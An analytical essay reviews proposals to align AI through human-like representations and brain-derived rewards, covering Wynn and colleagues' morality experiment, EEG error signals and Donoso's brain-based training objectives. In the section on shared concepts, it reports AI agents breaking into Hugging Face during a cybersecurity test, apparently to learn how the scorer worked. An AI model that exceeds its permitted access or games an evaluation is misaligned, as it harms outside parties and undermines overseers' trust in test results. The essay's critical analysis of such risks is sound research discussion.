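In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 to 100, and another 200 rated how similar the actions in each pair were. A simulated agent then learned from 25 of the actions over 1,000 turns. On each turn, it saw 10 of them chosen at random, picked one and received that action's morality score, plus a little noise, as its reward. It then chose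 among the other 25 actions without further feedback. Wynn and colleagues counted every choice of an action with a score below 50 as an ethical error.

The agent did not read the descriptions. It received a fixed table of how similar the actions were and predicted the scores of new actions from those of familiar ones. In one standard form, the prediction is

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the known scores, K holds the similarities among familiar actions, and K* holds the similarities between familiar and new ones.

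Suppose the agent knows the scores of two actions, given as points above or below 50. Stealing a quarter scores −40 and paying for a coffee scores +20. If these two actions have zero similarity to each other, the predicted score for a new action is the sum of their scores, each weighted by its similarity to the new action. A person might rate the similarity of refusing to pay a taxi driver as 0.8 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee. The prediction is then 0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × 20 = −30, so the agent avoids the action. A language model might swap the two similarities because of the word "pay". The prediction would then be 0.1 × (−40) + 0.8 × 20 = +12, and the agent would refuse to pay the driver.

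Wynn and colleagues ran this test 100 times with each of 20 language models' similarity tables. The more closely a table agreed with people's similarity ratings, the better the agent did on the new actions. This agreement had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the average morality score and −0.69 with the number of immoral choices. Agreement on pairs of one familiar and one new action mattered most, as their theory predicts.

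During the learning phase, the results were less clear. Agents with more human-like tables had higher average scores (0.36) but made immoral choices slightly more often (0.14). The same happened with compassion, integrity and loyalty, three of the nine other values the researchers tested. The researchers report that these agents chose more actions just below the cut-off of 50 and far fewer very bad ones. If so, the agents did explore more safely, but a simple count of errors doesn't show it.

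The researchers also moved each model's table gradually towards the human one, and performance improved. Because they changed the similarities directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations across existing models.

### What the human similarity table contains

In a control experiment, an agent that used people's similarity ratings made 38 immoral choices in 1,000 turns of learning, while one that used the length of the descriptions made 594. Length is a very weak baseline, though, since almost any similarity measure based on meaning should beat it.

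A more serious problem is that the human table may give the agent some of the moral judgments it is meant to learn. When people rate how similar two actions are, they may call two wrongs alike partly because both are wrong. The results for different values fit this explanation. On new actions, agreement with people helped a great deal with morality and integrity, less with enjoyability, and not at all with difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest instead that difficulty varies too much from person to person. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the part of the human table that the moral scores explain, then run the agents again.

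The result may not extend to real systems, because the actions have no consequences, the agent never has to plan, and it gets an accurate score after every choice. Nine chatbot models that read the descriptions directly were already close to perfect. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and representational alignment was only weakly correlated with their performance (0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices). These models could evidently identify which of the 50 actions people approve of. A more human-like representation would have to help in harder cases, where the right action is not obvious from a single sentence.

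### Shared concepts and opposite goals

The third premise is plausible for ordinary misunderstandings. A household robot that groups a handwritten letter with waste paper may throw it away when asked to tidy up. If the robot grouped objects as its owner does, the instruction would need fewer exceptions, and correcting it about a letter would also stop it from throwing away a birthday card. The owner could also better predict the robot's mistakes. Human-like concepts might make a network's features easier to interpret, though the evidence comes from only six networks.

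The objection is that such a system will understand what people want without necessarily pursuing it. A good representation helps an agent quickly learn whatever its teacher rewards. The prediction formula is linear in the known scores, y, so reversing the sign of every known score reverses the sign of every prediction. A teacher who rewards theft can therefore use the same human-like table to teach the agent, with two examples, that cheating the taxi driver is worth +30 instead of −30.

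Supporters can reply that most developers mean well, so quick learning helps more often than it harms. Wynn and colleagues themselves call representational alignment helpful but not sufficient. But their agent's only goal is to earn a high score from people, so the experiment tests how fast an agent learns human values when it is already trying to satisfy them. Many safety researchers worry most about whether an AI would try to satisfy them at all.

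Some failures of deployed AI systems are misunderstandings, such as when a car misreads an unfamiliar road scene or an assistant takes an instruction too literally, but others are not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, both published reports on the incident in August. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, which suggests that the problem was what they pursued, not how they perceived their surroundings.

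A more human-like concept of what a test permits might help in such a case, but only if training also made the agent act on that concept. Better concepts could even make a system with bad goals more dangerous by helping it predict what people will notice, expect and overlook.

### Error signals as a reward

Brain data can also serve as a reward, which affects goals more directly and does not require brain-like representations. When a person sees a mistake, their brain produces a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, that EEG can detect. This response is involuntary, so a person watching a robot can provide feedback without pressing a button or interrupting the task.

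Donoso lists studies from 2010 onwards that used such signals to guide learning agents in robotics. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) aimed to use them to make agents learn faster. Two later papers, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), criticize earlier methods for reducing the signal to "error" or "no error". They add that many of these systems need calibration for each user, which makes them hard to use widely.

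A yes-or-no error signal can mislead a robot when most of its moves are correct. If the robot makes 10 mistakes in 100 moves, and the detector correctly classifies 80 percent of the mistakes and 80 percent of the correct moves, the detector will flag 8 mistakes and 18 correct moves. A robot that treats every flagged move as a mistake will unlearn more good moves than bad ones. With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more mistakes. Using its estimated probability as a graded reward would make doubtful cases count less than clear ones.

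Even a perfect detector would register only the errors that the observer notices, such as a robot arm reaching for the wrong cup. It would miss a hidden flaw in a long computer program or a convincing lie, which are what people most need help catching when they supervise advanced AI.

### Valuation signals and reasoning traces

In 2026, Donoso, of the Swiss company Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, proposed two ways to use brain data in training general-purpose models. He presents them as a theoretical framework, and both are untested.

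The first, reinforcement learning from human brain, extends the usual training on people's ratings. For a prompt x and an answer y, training would maximize the average of

r(x, y) + α B(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here r is the score from a reward model trained on people's stated preferences, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model being trained and a reference model assign to the answer. The last term discourages the model from drifting too far from the reference. The new term, B, is a number derived from activity in brain regions that respond to rewards and value, such as the ventral striatum, and α sets its weight.

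Donoso argues that these signals are automatic and could therefore reveal values that ratings miss. But people don't always endorse their automatic responses on reflection. Suppose a writer rates honest criticism of a draft at 2.2 and flattery at 2.0, while the valuation signal is 0.1 for the criticism and 0.9 for the flattery. With α at 0.5 and the last term equal for both, the criticism totals 2.25 and the flattery 2.45. Adding the brain signal therefore trains the model to flatter, against the writer's considered preference.

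His suggestion to give less weight to ratings when the rater's brain activity indicates low confidence avoids this problem. But asking raters how sure they are would be cheaper, and any experiment should compare the two methods.

Nobody can scan a person reading every answer a model produces during training, so another network would have to predict B for most of the answers. As with predicted gaze in reward models, the prediction would contain no information about how anyone reacted to that answer. Training also reinforces answers that score highly, so it would tend to produce answers whose scores are too high because the predictor is wrong.

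The second proposal, chain of thought from human brain, applies to reasoning. For a problem x, the steps h so far and a possible next step z, it maximizes the average of

r(x, h, z) − β log [π(z|x, h) / π_ref(z|x, h)] − γ B(x, h, z)

In this formula, B comes from frontal regions involved in cognitive control. A high value indicates that the next step is unreliable and makes the model less likely to take it. If every possible next step has a high value, the model could go back and try another route.

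The signal may be hard to interpret. Donoso notes that one of the proposed regions, the anterior cingulate cortex, combines signals about rewards, errors and conflict, and that it is difficult to infer a mental process from activity in a region. A person may also hesitate over a step because it is unfamiliar, so the penalty could discourage correct but original reasoning. People may also work on a hard problem for days, far longer than anyone can stay in a scanner. Donoso suggests dividing long problems into short parts, but it is not known whether signals from short tasks would help with long ones.

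He cites as possible support a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used EEG to fit a language model's outputs to people's preferences in image generation. Fitting a model to preferences between pictures is a modest first step towards aligning it with moral values.

### Copying people's faults

Brain-like representations would not be enough to make an AI good, since people who deceive, exploit or kill others have them too. Mineault and colleagues accept this point. They would not want to copy warfare, systematic biases, favouritism towards one's own family, party, gender or race, or the mental shortcuts that leave people open to manipulation. They also reject copying one exemplary person, since even identical twins can lead very different lives.

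Their answer is to be selective and copy the robustness of perception, the capacity to cooperate, and the ability to work out what others think and feel. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by one of the roadmap's authors, also rejects importing brains "wholesale". It acknowledges that many of the most relevant abilities are poorly understood, including how people resist adversarial examples and balance competing rewards.

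It is easier to choose which human traits a network copies from a well-understood mechanism than from raw recordings. A brain loss rewards a network for predicting whatever the recording contains, including a participant's lower trust in strangers with foreign accents, if the participant has that bias. Experimenters can choose the people, the tasks and the brain regions, but they can't train a network to copy only the desirable part of a voxel's activity. The ability to understand other minds isn't safe by itself either, since con artists also use it to deceive people.

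How researchers use a brain recording may matter more than what it contains. For example, scans of people who are lying could provide labels for a detector that looks for similar patterns in an AI system, but they would be a bad target for a chatbot to imitate.

### Safety gains and capability gains

Most of the reported benefits, such as learning from fewer examples, recognizing degraded images and solving more logic problems, make systems more capable in general. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer methods that improve safety without drastically increasing capability. Donoso is less cautious and discusses brain-trained models as a possible route to artificial general intelligence and beyond.

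Gains in capability and safety overlap. A car that sees better in fog, for example, is both more capable and safer. The worry about capability gains applies mainly to systems that act on their own, where better generalization also helps in carrying out a harmful plan. At present this worry is minor, because brain data has added little that larger datasets or another network's representations could not supply more cheaply, so it is unlikely to speed up AI development much. If the method became far more effective, its risks would grow along with its benefits.

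Researchers could measure the balance by comparing equally accurate networks and checking whether the one trained on human data makes fewer mistakes that surprise people. If it does, that would be a safety gain that doesn't come from higher accuracy.

### Whose brains, and with what consent

People can't choose what their brains do in a scanner the way they choose what to write in a survey. Donoso describes brain data as an unfiltered product of thinking that comes before voluntary action and could help predict it. He calls for stronger consent procedures, for clear rules on security, anonymity and ownership, and for measures to protect freedom of thought. Most existing recordings come from scientific or medical research, so he wants the risks reassessed before anyone uses these recordings to train general-purpose models.

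He suggests that AI systems could adjust the length, complexity or tone of their answers in response to signs of attention, stress or fatigue in the user's brain. But a company could use the same signals to find out which answers keep people using the system, or which arguments persuade them when they are tired.

The recordings also come from very few people. The language and speech studies that Donoso cites as evidence that small samples can suffice had six and eight participants. Such samples may be acceptable for learning how brains process speech sounds, which differ little between speakers of the same language. They are much harder to defend for studying fairness or loyalty, on which cultures and individuals disagree. Donoso points out that ordinary training on human ratings already relies on limited groups of people, and hopes that brain data will reveal more universal mechanisms. But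 adding raters costs much less than adding hours of scanning, and even Wynn and colleagues, who needed only an online survey, collected their ratings from English-speaking internet users in one country.
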